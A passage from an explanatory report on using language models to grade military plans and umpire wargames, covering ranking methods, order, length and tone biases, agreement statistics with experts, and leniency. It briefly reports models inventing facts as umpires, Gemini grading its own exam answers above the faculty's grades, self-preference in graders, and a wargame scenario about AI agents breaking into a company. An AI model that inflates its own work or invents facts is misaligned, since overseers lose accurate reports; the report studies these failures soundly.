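|---|---|---|
| Accomplishes the mission | 5 | 3 |
| Feasibility | 4 | 3 |
| Acceptable risk | 2 | 4 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 |
| Total with equal weights | 14 | 13 |
| Total with risk counted twice | 16 | 17 |

The hill road scores higher than the river when all criteria count equally, but lower when risk counts double. If risk has weight *w*, the totals are 12 + 2*w* for the hill road and 9 + 4*w* for the river, which are equal at *w* = 1.5. The commander should set the weights before seeing the totals, because setting them afterward amounts to choosing the plan. The staff should also report the tipping point of 1.5, since a commander who thinks risk matters "somewhat more" than the other criteria may not have intended a weight above or below it. Legal requirements shouldn't have a weight, because speed can't make up for an illegal target.

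A checklist makes a score easier to inspect, but it may do little about bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. They asked each model for an overall verdict, and also for separate verdicts on six criteria, which they averaged. With the separate verdicts, the effect of irrelevant cues was about the same or slightly larger for seven models and about four points in a hundred smaller for the eighth. These were comparisons of short answers, and researchers have tested checklists against free judgement more directly in legal scoring.

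### Turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking

Instead of scoring each plan, the grader can compare two at a time and pick the better one. This removes the need to decide what a score of 4 means, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 3 for 3 plans to 44,850 for 300.

The standard way to turn the verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each plan *i* a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

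$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Suppose a grader compares three evacuation plans, by hill road, river and air, 30 times per pair. The hill road beats the river 20 times to 10 and the air plan 24 to 6, and the river beats the air plan 20 to 10. The method looks for strengths that make each plan's expected wins match its actual wins, which are 44 for the hill road, 30 for the river and 16 for the air plan. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 do this exactly. For example, the hill road should win 4/(4+2), or two thirds, of its 30 comparisons with the river and 4/(4+1), or four fifths, of its 30 with the air plan, which makes 20 + 24 = 44 wins.

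With this method, the grader doesn't have to judge every pair. If it had never compared the hill road with the air plan, the other two results would still give strengths of 4, 2 and 1, which imply that the hill road would beat the air plan 80 percent of the time. For 300 plans, a few thousand well-chosen comparisons could replace the 44,850 needed to cover every pair.

The prediction assumes that all the plans lie on a single scale from weak to strong, but military plans often don't. The hill road might beat the river because it is faster, the river might beat the air plan because it is quieter, and the air plan might beat the hill road because the militia can't ambush it. If the grader chose the winner in 20 of 30 comparisons for each pair, every plan would have 30 wins, and all three would get the same strength. A commander would see a three-way tie, even though the grader had a clear preference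 in every pair. The commander would therefore do well to check the verdicts for each pair before trusting the ranking.

The strengths also describe the grader's preferences rather than the quality of the plans. If one model prefers the hill road in 20 of 30 comparisons, that does not mean the hill road has a two-thirds chance of being better.

### When the order decides the verdict

The order in which a model reads two plans can change which one it prefers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had three models compare pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent and Claude-v1 in 24 percent. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first 75 percent of the time. The test was hard because the answers were so alike that people sometimes couldn't tell them apart.

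Order affects the best current models much less. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and compared how many verdicts changed when they swapped the order with how many changed when they simply asked again. Swapping changed at most six more verdicts in 100 than repetition did, compared with 37 more for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for GPT-4o, two older models. They conclude that the order effect "has almost disappeared" from the current generation of models.

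Six in 100 is too optimistic as a general rule. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far 21 graders departed from an even split of wins between the two positions. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which picked one position in about 69 percent of comparisons. They also tested some graders by swapping the order of the answers. Half the graders tested this way changed at least 9 percent of their verdicts on ordinary chatbot questions, and at least 17 percent on harder questions with a right answer. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, found that four small open models changed between 32 and 50 percent of their verdicts on hard pairs. A headquarters that must run a small model on its own closed network should probably expect numbers closer to these than to six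 in 100.

A model's order effect on one task doesn't reliably predict its order effect on another. GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight graders without a clear order effect in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on chatbot answers that contain advertising, but it had the fourth-largest effect of the 21 models in Norman and colleagues' study. Norman and colleagues had switched off the model's reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points off an even split in their study, but it strongly favoured the second summary when comparing summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). Measuring a grader's order effect on military plans therefore requires testing it on military plans presented in both orders.

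Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal order bias. When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons with the order unchanged, none of the four models changed a verdict, but swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts. Qwen 3 8B, the most order-biased grader in Norman and colleagues' study, was also nearly perfectly repeatable.

Zheng and colleagues proposed the usual remedy for order bias, which is to ask for each comparison in both orders, count a win only if the two verdicts agree, and otherwise call a tie. Comparing every pair among 300 plans this way takes 89,700 verdicts. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid to have the five 2026 models compare short answers, that would cost between about $30 and $650, but comparing whole plans would cost much more. Typed decision models are about 37 times cheaper than these graders, but all eight had an order bias, so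 asking in both orders is even more important with them.

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) points out that the two-order rule filters out unstable verdicts without resolving them. One model in that study of image-editing graders reversed 60.9 percent of its verdicts when the order was swapped, compared with 10.5 percent when the same comparison was simply repeated, so the rule would leave verdicts on well under half the pairs. The discarded verdicts are probably of little value. Shaik and colleagues found that the first verdict was correct on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs that survived a swap, but on only 47 to 51 percent of those that did not, which is about chance. A planner should compare the discarded pairs personally.

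*DIAL* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model can also include the order effect by treating position as a variable that changes between comparisons. A simple version multiplies the strength of whichever plan comes first by a constant. If the constant is 1.5, the hill road would beat the river 75 percent of the time when it comes first and 57 percent when it comes second. The staff can estimate the constant only if the plans take turns being listed first. Gondara and colleagues did not alternate the order in their tournament, so the answer listed first always took the first position. One grader selected the first-listed of four answers 67.5 percent of the time, and another selected the last-listed one 44.6 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

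### Length, padding and tone

In 2023, some models also favored longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each item without adding any information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91.3 percent of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 8.7 percent.

The bias toward longer answers has since shrunk or reversed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders, though they used only one rubric. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers and found that all five 2026 models switched to the other answer often enough to count as biased against padding. That seems better than rewarding padding, but it could count against a sound plan whose annexes repeat the same timetable for different readers, as annexes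 often do.

Tone still affects grading. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful voice cut the accuracy of a typical decision model from 99 to 42 percent, and Lukassen and colleagues report that tone affects the 2026 language models about as much. Some of the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, which would justify a lower grade. Operation orders are rarely written in an emotional tone, so this effect may not come up often. Adding an invented citation to the better answer also made graders more likely to choose the worse one. That is more worrying for plans, because they constantly refer to reports the grader has never seen.

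A staff can test for all this by making a second copy of a plan, changing its presentation but not its content, and checking whether the score changes.

### Rules or judgement

Researchers have given much less attention to how far a grader may depart from the rubric, although wargamers have argued about this for two hundred years. Epstein (2026) tests the wargamers' methods on models in the October preprint *Thumb on the scale*.

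Officers in the early Prussian wargame, Kriegsspiel, settled each move with tables and dice, down to the effect of a cannon on a line of infantry. By the 1870s many umpires had dropped the tables, which were too slow, and ruled from experience. That made the game faster but introduced the umpire's biases, and both approaches have been used since. The US Naval War College's handbook calls them rigid and free umpiring. Semi-rigid umpiring falls between them, with rules that produce a result and an umpire who may change it. Stephen Downes-Martin, who has written on how umpiring fails, calls the umpire the dominant player, because whoever decides what each move achieves controls what everyone else sees as reality. In Epstein's reading, most model grading today, where the prompt includes a rubric and the model chooses the score, is closest to free umpiring.

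His test uses nine games of an exercise with scripted players. In each game the players take 42 actions, making 378 in all. For every action the player states a chance of success and gives arguments for and against. The umpire turns these into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides. Under the rulebook the target is

$$\text{target} = \text{round}\left(\frac{100 - \text{stated percent}}{5}\right) + 1$$

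kept between 1 and 20. The umpire adds a modifier to the roll, which is the number of arguments for minus the number against, limited to three either way, plus any adjustment for the player's resources. The action succeeds if the roll plus the modifier reaches the target.

In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60 percent chance, so the target is 9. The die shows 10, and a modifier of 2 brings the total to 12, so the action succeeds. Epstein then gives Gemini 3.1 Pro the same action and roll and lets it set the target and modifier. It sets the target at 12 with no modifier, so the action fails. Because the roll is the same each time, any difference in the outcome comes from the umpire.

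He compares four methods. In Rigid, the rulebook sets the numbers and no model takes part. In Semi-Rigid, a model starts from the rulebook's numbers and may adjust them within limits if it gives a reason. In Free, the model sets the target itself and treats the player's odds as one more claim. The fourth method uses a panel of four models. Each rules as in Free without seeing the others' views, and the median is the result.

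The experiment has serious limits. Epstein is re-judging an exercise built by the consultancy he founded, which could profit from wider use of these methods. No one has peer-reviewed the paper. The scenario is the break-in at the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, rather than a military operation, and its roles include the investigators and the regulator. Above all, the exercise has no correct answers and no human umpires ruled on the same actions, so Epstein can measure how much the rulings change but can't tell which are right. He also hasn't tested whether ordinary grading with a rubric behaves the same way.

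### Running the same grader twice

Epstein had two models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, rule on all the actions again. The share of outcomes that changed is the noise floor. Under Semi-Rigid, Opus changed 2.9 percent of outcomes and Gemini 6.1 percent. Under Free, Opus changed 15.9 percent and Gemini 13.5 percent. A plan that passed a check under Free might well fail if the same model judged the same plan again. The repeats ran six weeks after the first runs, so updates to the models may account for some of the difference.

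As Epstein acknowledges, a grader with a fixed starting point can be expected to vary less, but the size of the gap is useful to know. Copying the rulebook does not fully explain the lower variation. Under Semi-Rigid, Opus varied less than Gemini even though it kept the rulebook's target on only 16.4 percent of rulings, compared with 92.9 percent for Gemini.

In this exercise, however, the starting point is the player's own claim about its chances. In the military equivalent, the drafting model would score its own plan and the grader would adjust that score. The scores would be steady, but only because they were tied to the drafting model's opinion of its own work. A better starting point would be a score based on a calculation, such as how many people the buses can move before the ceasefire ends. The grader could then raise or lower that score by one point, with a written reason.

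Comparisons between two graders also have to account for the noise floor. When Epstein swapped Opus for Gemini, 7.7 percent of outcomes changed under Semi-Rigid and 17.5 percent under Free. Two graders with no real difference between them would still disagree at about the average of their noise floors, which was 4.4 percent for Semi-Rigid and 14.7 percent for Free. The swap therefore added only about three points under either method, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that. On this evidence, a staff choosing a grader should spend less time on which model to buy and more on how tightly to constrain it.

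A grader's verdicts vary less between runs when one option is clearly better. In Lukassen and colleagues' comparisons of two answers, the 2026 language models changed between 2 and 9 percent of their verdicts on a repeat when the questions were open-ended, and at most 3 percent when one answer had been written to be plainly worse. Running a grader several times and taking the majority verdict should reduce this noise, and a majority of five helped a little in Google DeepMind's puzzle tests. Majority voting can't help much when the grader is evenly split on a plan, and it doesn't remove a bias that every run shares, such as a preference for the option shown second.

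### A panel of four models

Epstein's panel consisted of Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. It changed the rulebook's outcome for 40 of the 378 actions, 24 from failure to success and 16 from success to failure. Because most of these changes cancelled out, the number of successes rose only from 271 under the rulebook to 279 under the panel. Similarly, two graders at a gate for military plans could each pass 70 percent of the plans but pass different ones, and the staff would have to compare the verdicts one by one to find out.

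In Epstein's study, disagreement among the panel's members did not reveal the hard cases, though the expectation that it would is part of a panel's appeal. Epstein had predicted that the panel would overturn the rulebook more often when its members' views were far apart. It overturned 9.1 percent of outcomes when their views were close together and 10.5 percent when they were far apart, and the correlation was 0.02. Members could also declare themselves unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Epstein took this option from human wargames, where the number of unsure votes is informative. A member counted as unsure if its confidence fell below 40 percent, and the lowest any reported was 56 percent. A commander should not rely on disagreement or unsure votes to find the plans that need a human reader.

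Dropping one member changed 3.8 percent of the panel's outcomes on average, so no single model controlled the result. Epstein ran the panel only once, so we can't tell whether it is more stable than a single grader. It may also be no more accurate, since its models can make the same mistakes.

Combining each of the members' numbers separately can also give a misleading result. On one action the four models gave targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12 and modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6, which made the chances of success 50, 65, 65 and 75 percent. The targets alone overstate the disagreement, since the models with targets of 11 and 17 gave the same chance of success. Epstein at first took the median target and the median modifier separately, which can produce a combination that no member proposed. He switched to calculating each member's chance of success and taking the median of those. For the same reason,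 a panel that scores plans on several criteria should normally combine its members' totals and look at the separate criteria only to see why the members differ.

How much this matters depends on what the staff wants to conclude. The exercise produced four published findings, and Epstein traced each to the rulings behind it. One finding, that a new generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings. It held in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number changed on the second run of every grader he repeated. Another finding, that the players would adopt a condition on the release of future agents, rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every grader's first run and in all but one of the repeat runs, where it held in eight.

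Epstein offers this as a hypothesis, since it rests on four findings from one exercise, but it seems to hold for plans too. The conclusion that most of 300 plans are short of transport can be right even if the grader is noisy. But a ranking that puts Plan 212 first may depend on two or three verdicts, and the staff should count them before acting on it.

### Models as umpires in military wargames

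*Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) describes how a few seminars at the US Army War College have used models to help umpire Pacific Strategy, a three-day exercise about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Student teams submit written plans, usually five to ten pages long. The faculty upload both sides' plans, the scenario and course material, and the model looks for points where the plans collide and recommends an outcome. When the moves lead to large-scale combat, the faculty decide who wins and the model estimates the losses. In one turn, it reported that a landing in southern Taiwan had failed, with the loss of about 70 percent of two amphibious brigades.

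The faculty deliberately gave the model no criteria for its recommendations. It chose three: the balance of risk against decisiveness, the integration of military domains, and the involvement of allies. These happened to fit the curriculum, but the model might choose others on the next turn, so the two sides' results might not be comparable across turns. Spahr and colleagues suggest that future teams give the model a list of what to look for, which would move the game from free towards semi-rigid umpiring. They call the results "universally positive" but also report that the model sometimes invented facts and that instructors had to correct its reports. They don't say how many corrections the instructors made, and they didn't run the same turn twice or have the faculty rule independently for comparison.

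In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre tested language models in a wargame called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. Models first played a whole game without people. The Centre reports that the story held together well but that there were "critical procedural failures". When people and models then played together, the models were good at explaining the rules but poor at applying them accurately. For the last phase, the staff rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the models followed them much better and gave clearer rulings. This agrees with Epstein's result that tighter rules make umpires steadier, although people who had already played once may also have become better at using the models. The published account gives no figures for any of the three phases, so readers can't tell how often the improved umpire still ruled incorrectly.

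## How far model grades agree with military experts

A grader can give a plan the same score every time and still be wrong. Because plans have no answer key, testers usually have qualified people grade the same plans and measure how closely the model's grades match theirs. The result depends heavily on which plans are in the test, who grades them and which statistic the testers report. There is little public military evidence of this kind, and the most direct test covers only whether a plan is legal.

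### Setting up the comparison

A headquarters that wants to use a grader to screen evacuation plans needs test plans that range from good to bad, because a grader that passes everything would get a perfect result on a set of sound plans. The staff could collect plans from past exercises, make copies with planted flaws, and add drafts from a weaker model. They shouldn't use the grader's own scores to sort the plans into good and bad, because plans it had marked too low by mistake would end up in the "bad" group and make the grader look stricter with bad plans than it is.

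At least two experts then grade every plan without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They also can't see the model grader's score or each other's, because an officer who has seen a 2 is more likely to give a 2. The experts can discuss their differences afterwards and settle on a verdict, but the staff should keep the original grades as a record of how much they disagreed.

The staff should compare the experts' grades with each other before comparing the model's grades with theirs. If two experienced planners often disagree, the rubric is probably vague, and finding this out takes less work before the model is tested. The staff should also report wrong passes and wrong rejections separately, because a grader that makes ten errors of one kind has the same accuracy as a grader that makes ten of the other, although the consequences are very different.

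### When 90 percent agreement means little

Percent agreement is the share of plans on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when a grader is nearly useless. For example, if an expert marks 90 of 100 plans as sound and a model marks all 100 as sound, they agree on 90% of the plans, even though the model missed all 10 that the expert marked as flawed.

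| | Model: flawed | Model: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: flawed | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Expert: sound | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The model and the expert agreed on 90 of the 100 plans, both passing 88 and failing two. But the model passed six of the eight plans that the expert considered flawed. A grader that passed every plan would have agreed with the expert on 92.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that subtracts the agreement two graders would reach by chance:

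$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader gave verdicts at random, at its usual rates. In the example, the expert grades 8 percent of plans as flawed and the model 6 percent. By chance, both verdicts would be "flawed" on 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.0048 of the plans and "sound" on 0.92 × 0.94 = 0.8648, so $p_e$ is about 0.87. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the rubber stamp would get, means agreement no better than chance.

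If half of the 100 plans had been flawed, and the model had missed five of those and wrongly faulted five of the others, agreement would still be 90 percent, but kappa would be 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of plans as well as on the grader, so kappas from tests with different mixes aren't directly comparable. For a gate, the miss rate and the false alarm rate are more useful than either statistic. In the table, the grader missed 6 of the 8 flawed plans (75 percent) and wrongly faulted 4 of the other 92 (about 4 percent), which is enough to reject it.

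### Statistics for scores and rankings

Ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalises large gaps more. In the common quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the difference, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference between the paired scores}}{\text{mean squared difference if the pairs were shuffled at random}}$$

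If the mean squared difference between a grader's scores and an expert's is 0.8, and randomly shuffling the grader's scores would raise it to 2.0 on average, quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.8/2.0 = 0.6.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, ignores the scores and compares only the order in which the two graders put the plans. When there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

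where *n* is the number of plans and *d* is the difference between the two ranks of each plan. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose an expert ranks five plans from 1 to 5 and the grader ranks the same plans 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Four plans are off by one place, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. That looks like a good result, yet the grader put the wrong plan first.

Rank correlation also can't detect leniency. If an expert scores four plans 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the grader scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, ρ is 1, although the two never give the same score. Weighted kappa falls to about 0.71 because of the one-point shift. The shift wouldn't matter if the staff only wanted to know which plan to read first. But if plans needed a score of 3 or more to pass, the expert would pass two of these plans and the grader three.

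### How far experts agree with each other

A model's agreement with experts should be compared with the experts' agreement with each other, because disagreement between experts limits how well any grader can score. If two experts give the same pass-or-fail verdict on 60 percent of plans, a grader must contradict one of them on each of the other 40 percent, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 80 percent. A model that agrees with experts 70 percent of the time looks poor if the experts agree with each other 95 percent of the time, but about as good as another expert if they agree 70 percent of the time.

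A grader can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, so the name people often give to expert agreement, the "human ceiling", is a little misleading. If two experts are each right on 90 percent of plans and make their mistakes independently, they agree with each other 82 percent of the time, while a perfect grader would agree with each of them 90 percent of the time. A grader can also exceed the ceiling by copying one expert's habits, and the agreement figure alone doesn't distinguish this from grading better than the experts.

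Experts can also make the same mistake. Two officers from the same staff college may both assume that an ally will open its port, and a model trained on the same doctrine may fail to flag the assumption. All three would then pass the plan, and measured agreement would be high even if the assumption were wrong. Where there is a fact to check, such as a planted flaw or the number of people the buses can carry, the staff should score the grader against that fact and use expert opinion for the rest.

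An experiment at the US Army War College gives some idea of how much expert grades vary. In early 2026, eight faculty members on three panels gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that students take after their core courses (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, 2026). They examined each model in spoken conversation and graded it on integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. Claude averaged 3.98 out of 4.33, and the other three averaged between 3.28 and 3.38.

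One panel gave Gemini an A-minus, another gave it a B-plus, and the third graded it lower still. The standard deviation of each of the four models' grades was between 0.26 and 0.32, about one step on the letter scale. Some of this variation came from differences between the sessions rather than disagreement between graders. The panels met separately and asked their own follow-up questions, with some sessions lasting 15 minutes and others an hour. Gemini's voice also became garbled as the sessions went on, and one examiner said its first answer alone would have earned high grades.

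The grades also depended on who was grading. All eight examiners knew they were examining AI systems. One examiner gave grades averaging in the A range but predicted below-average to failing grades in the survey afterwards. Boyce and colleagues recommend calibrating the graders in future rounds. A headquarters that had only one officer grade its test plans could easily mistake that officer's habits for the standard.

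Whether a model passed depends on the rule used. Students must earn at least a B in every category. ChatGPT's lowest category score was 2.67, a B-minus, but Boyce and colleagues counted it among the four models that passed because its combined grades were high enough. Anyone setting a passing standard for plans must also choose between an average and a minimum for each category, and a comparison with experts is fair only if both sides use the same rule.

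The faculty did all the grading, and Boyce and colleagues did not test a model grader against them. The closest comparison came when the faculty asked Gemini to grade itself. It gave itself A, A and A-minus, while the faculty gave it B, B and B-plus. Boyce and colleagues suggest next having a language model grade the transcripts in parallel. That would be a useful test if the faculty graded first, without seeing the model's grades.

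### Lawyers' checklists

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) test model graders on military decisions more directly in *WARBENCH*. Nine models wrote courses of action for 136 anonymised scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Three of them, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also graded these, deciding by majority vote whether each course of action broke the law of armed conflict. Three experts in military law had first turned the legal principles into checklists. The checklist for proportionality, the rule against civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, weighs the expected advantage against the expected harm, using earlier cases as a guide.

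The researchers compared the verdicts of five models with the consensus of human experts on 27 of the scenarios. Each model judged the same material with and without the checklist. On average, the models agreed with the experts in 88.9 percent of cases with the checklist and 71.1 percent without it. The average false alarm rate was 6.2 percent with the checklist and 20.0 percent without it.

Li and colleagues do not list miss rates with these results, but the misses can be calculated. The individual false alarm rates are all 0, 7.7, 15.4 or 23.1 percent, which are 0, 1, 2 and 3 out of 13. So 13 of the 27 cases complied with the law and 14 broke it. The miss counts below are each model's total errors minus its false alarms.

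| Grader | Misses with checklist (of 14) | False alarms with checklist (of 13) | Misses without (of 14) | False alarms without (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

On average, the graders missed about 37 percent of violations without the checklist. With it, they were 88.9 percent accurate but still missed about 16 percent of violations, and these misses outnumbered false alarms by 11 to 4.

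Twenty-seven cases are too few to choose between the models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro each got 25 right, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 77 to 98 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro's single miss out of 14 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 1 to 31 percent. The evidence that the checklist helps is stronger, because every model got four or five more cases right with it, though all five judged the same cases.

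Some of that benefit may come from shared definitions. The checklist states where the experts draw the line between acceptable and excessive harm, which a model would otherwise have to guess. If so, the gain shows that models can apply a written standard, but it is weaker evidence that they understand the law. Applying a written standard is still useful to a headquarters whose lawyers want theirs applied to 300 plans.

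Violations also made up about half of the test cases, and they would probably be much rarer in real plans from a trained staff. If only 5 percent of plans were illegal and the grader's average error rates with the checklist stayed the same, agreement with the experts would rise from 89 to about 93 percent, but kappa would fall from 0.78 to 0.53. About six of every ten plans that the grader faulted would be lawful. A headquarters therefore has to estimate how common violations are before it can predict how much of the lawyers' time false alarms will take.

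The 27-case comparison covers legal compliance but not tactical quality, which WARBENCH also has models score on a ten-point scale. The tactical score covers the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of the force's own troops. A checklist suits legal questions because a plan normally states what it will attack, so a grader can look for a hospital among the targets. Tactical quality may depend on things the plan doesn't state, such as whether the enemy will commit its reserve too early. The three models that graded the whole benchmark also graded their own courses of action, which raises the separate problem of self-preference, a grader's tendency to favour its own work.

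### A grader stricter than the expert

A study of air traffic control compares model and human scores in more detail. The task is much smaller than planning but has a similar danger, because an instruction can be in perfect professional style and still be wrong for the situation. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the pilot's radio calls from a flight around San Francisco Bay and had them answer as the controller. GPT-5.5 then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, and a human expert rescored 180 of them.

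On overall quality, weighted kappa between the grader and the expert was 0.60 and Spearman's ρ was 0.67. By the usual labels, that kappa is on the border between "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. The grader was stricter than the expert by 0.79 points on average (3.12 against 3.91). Ghazanfari and colleagues call this the safer direction of bias for a screening tool. That would be true for a tool that decides which plans pass, since a strict grader tends to raise false alarms rather than miss flaws.

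That reading assumes the expert was right, and one of the published examples casts doubt on it. A pilot was looking out for a helicopter, and a model's reply gave an altitude limit and mentioned traffic approaching a runway. GPT-5.5 gave the reply an overall score of 1 and wrote that the runway traffic was invented. The expert gave it 5 on every criterion, including freedom from invention. At least one of them was wrong, but only one expert scored the 180 replies, so there is no second opinion to show whether the model was too harsh or the expert was careless.

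The expert scored replies higher than the grader did, by 0.40 points on those the grader had scored 4 or 5, 0.91 on those around 3, and 1.44 on those scored 1 or 2. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that the grader is especially harsh on bad output. But they chose the replies by the grader's scores, and its average for the lowest group was 1.13 on a scale that starts at 1. The expert could hardly have scored that group lower, so a large gap there was almost guaranteed. The overall difference is probably real, since the expert also gave higher scores in the top group, where much lower scores were possible.

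Agreement was weaker within each of the three groups than the overall figure of 0.67, and weakest among the best work. The rank correlation was 0.44 for the lowest scores, 0.36 for the middle and 0.20 for the highest. The study notes that correlations always shrink when a group covers a narrow range, so 0.20 doesn't measure the grader's overall performance. It is still the relevant figure for a commander who must pick the best of the top ten plans out of 300. On this evidence, a grader can separate poor work from good work fairly well, but its ranking of the good work deserves little trust.

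Agreement was closer (ρ = 0.86) when the researchers averaged the scores for each of the nine models and ranked the models. Errors on individual replies partly cancel out in an average. A grader could therefore be good enough to help a headquarters choose between two drafting models but not good enough to judge a particular plan.

Agreement also varied by criterion. Rank correlation was highest for whether the instruction was correct, at 0.63, and lowest for the use of the aircraft's call sign, at 0.35. Both graders gave nearly every reply a high score for call signs, which left almost no ranking to agree on, so the low correlation probably doesn't indicate real disagreement. The disagreement on phraseology is clearer, since the expert scored more than a point higher on average and weighted kappa was only 0.36. For plans, too, the staff should report agreement separately for each criterion,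 because good agreement on format could hide poor agreement on feasibility.

Two features of the study probably raised the agreement. The expert's scoring sheet showed the grader's scores next to the boxes for the expert's own, which Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge probably inflated the agreement. The grader was also given the real controller's reply as one example of a correct answer. A grader of military plans would usually have no such example, so a staff shouldn't expect agreement of 0.60 just from using a similar model.

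### From questions and battles to full plans

Other military studies are related but do not test a grader on plans. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 2,638 open-ended questions about American military doctrine and defence news. The model GPT-OSS-120B scores the answers for correctness, completeness, relevance and overall quality. Five practitioners from a defence company audited a sample of 400 items, half open-ended and half multiple choice, and every item met the standard for acceptance. However, an item could fail one criterion and still be accepted, and because every item passed, the audit gives little indication of how strict the auditors were.

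That audit assessed the quality of the questions, not whether the model marks answers as an officer would. Marking these answers is also easier than grading plans, because each of Park and colleagues' questions has a reference answer drawn from a particular passage of doctrine or news, while two sound evacuation plans may have hardly a sentence in common.

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) compared language models with a human baseline of officers of various ranks. Both analysed the resources, causes and later effects in ten historical battles, with names, dates and places removed. The study compared their analyses with each other and with what actually happened. This measures how well models and officers analyse a battle, but a model could match an officer's analysis and still grade a plan differently.

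As a precaution, Doumanas and colleagues asked the models whether each disguised scenario resembled a known battle, and the models failed to identify any of the ten. The same check would be useful in any test of a grader, especially one built from famous campaigns. A grader that recognises the battle may mark the plan by its known result, and would then seem far better at judging plans than it will be when the outcome is unknown.

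None of these studies compares a model's grades with officers' grades on full operational plans. WARBENCH comes closest, with 27 legal verdicts. A headquarters that needs this comparison for its own plans will probably have to run its own test, and the main thing it will need is experts' time. With 100 flawed plans in the test, an observed miss rate of 16 percent would have a 95 percent interval of about 10 to 24 percent, which is narrow enough to be useful. Measuring false alarms would require adding 100 sound plans. If two officers spent an hour on each of the 200 plans, the grading would take 400 officer-hours. An hour may be too little, since Li and colleagues needed three to five hours to verify and annotate each of their scenarios, which are much shorter than an operational plan.

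## Leniency and preference for a model's own writing

Two biases can push a grader's errors in one direction, which does more harm than errors that fall evenly on all plans. Leniency is a tendency to give higher scores, or pass more plans, than qualified people would. Self-preference is a tendency to score one's own output, or that of a related model, above equally good work by others. A headquarters that uses the same model to draft and check plans may get both biases, and they need different remedies.

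### Two kinds of lenient grader

A grader that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking, and the staff can undo the leniency by raising the pass mark. But suppose experts score three evacuation plans 8, 11 and 14 out of 20, and a grader gives them 13, 13 and 14. It scored the best plan correctly and the worst one five points too high. Raising the pass mark or subtracting points can't separate the worst plan from the middle one, because the grader missed what was wrong with the worst plan.

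The second kind of leniency is easy to fall into because a grader can pass a plan without looking for flaws but must find one to reject it. In one scenario from WARBENCH, Li and colleagues' benchmark of military courses of action, rebels hold a building that shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan forbids the tanks to fire explosive rounds at the building, so that it won't collapse on the hospital. Elsewhere, the plan orders snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that some of those vehicles are parked in the courtyard, so the fires could kill the civilians the plan claims to protect. A grader that reads only the paragraph on proportionality will pass the plan.

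### Graders that seldom reject

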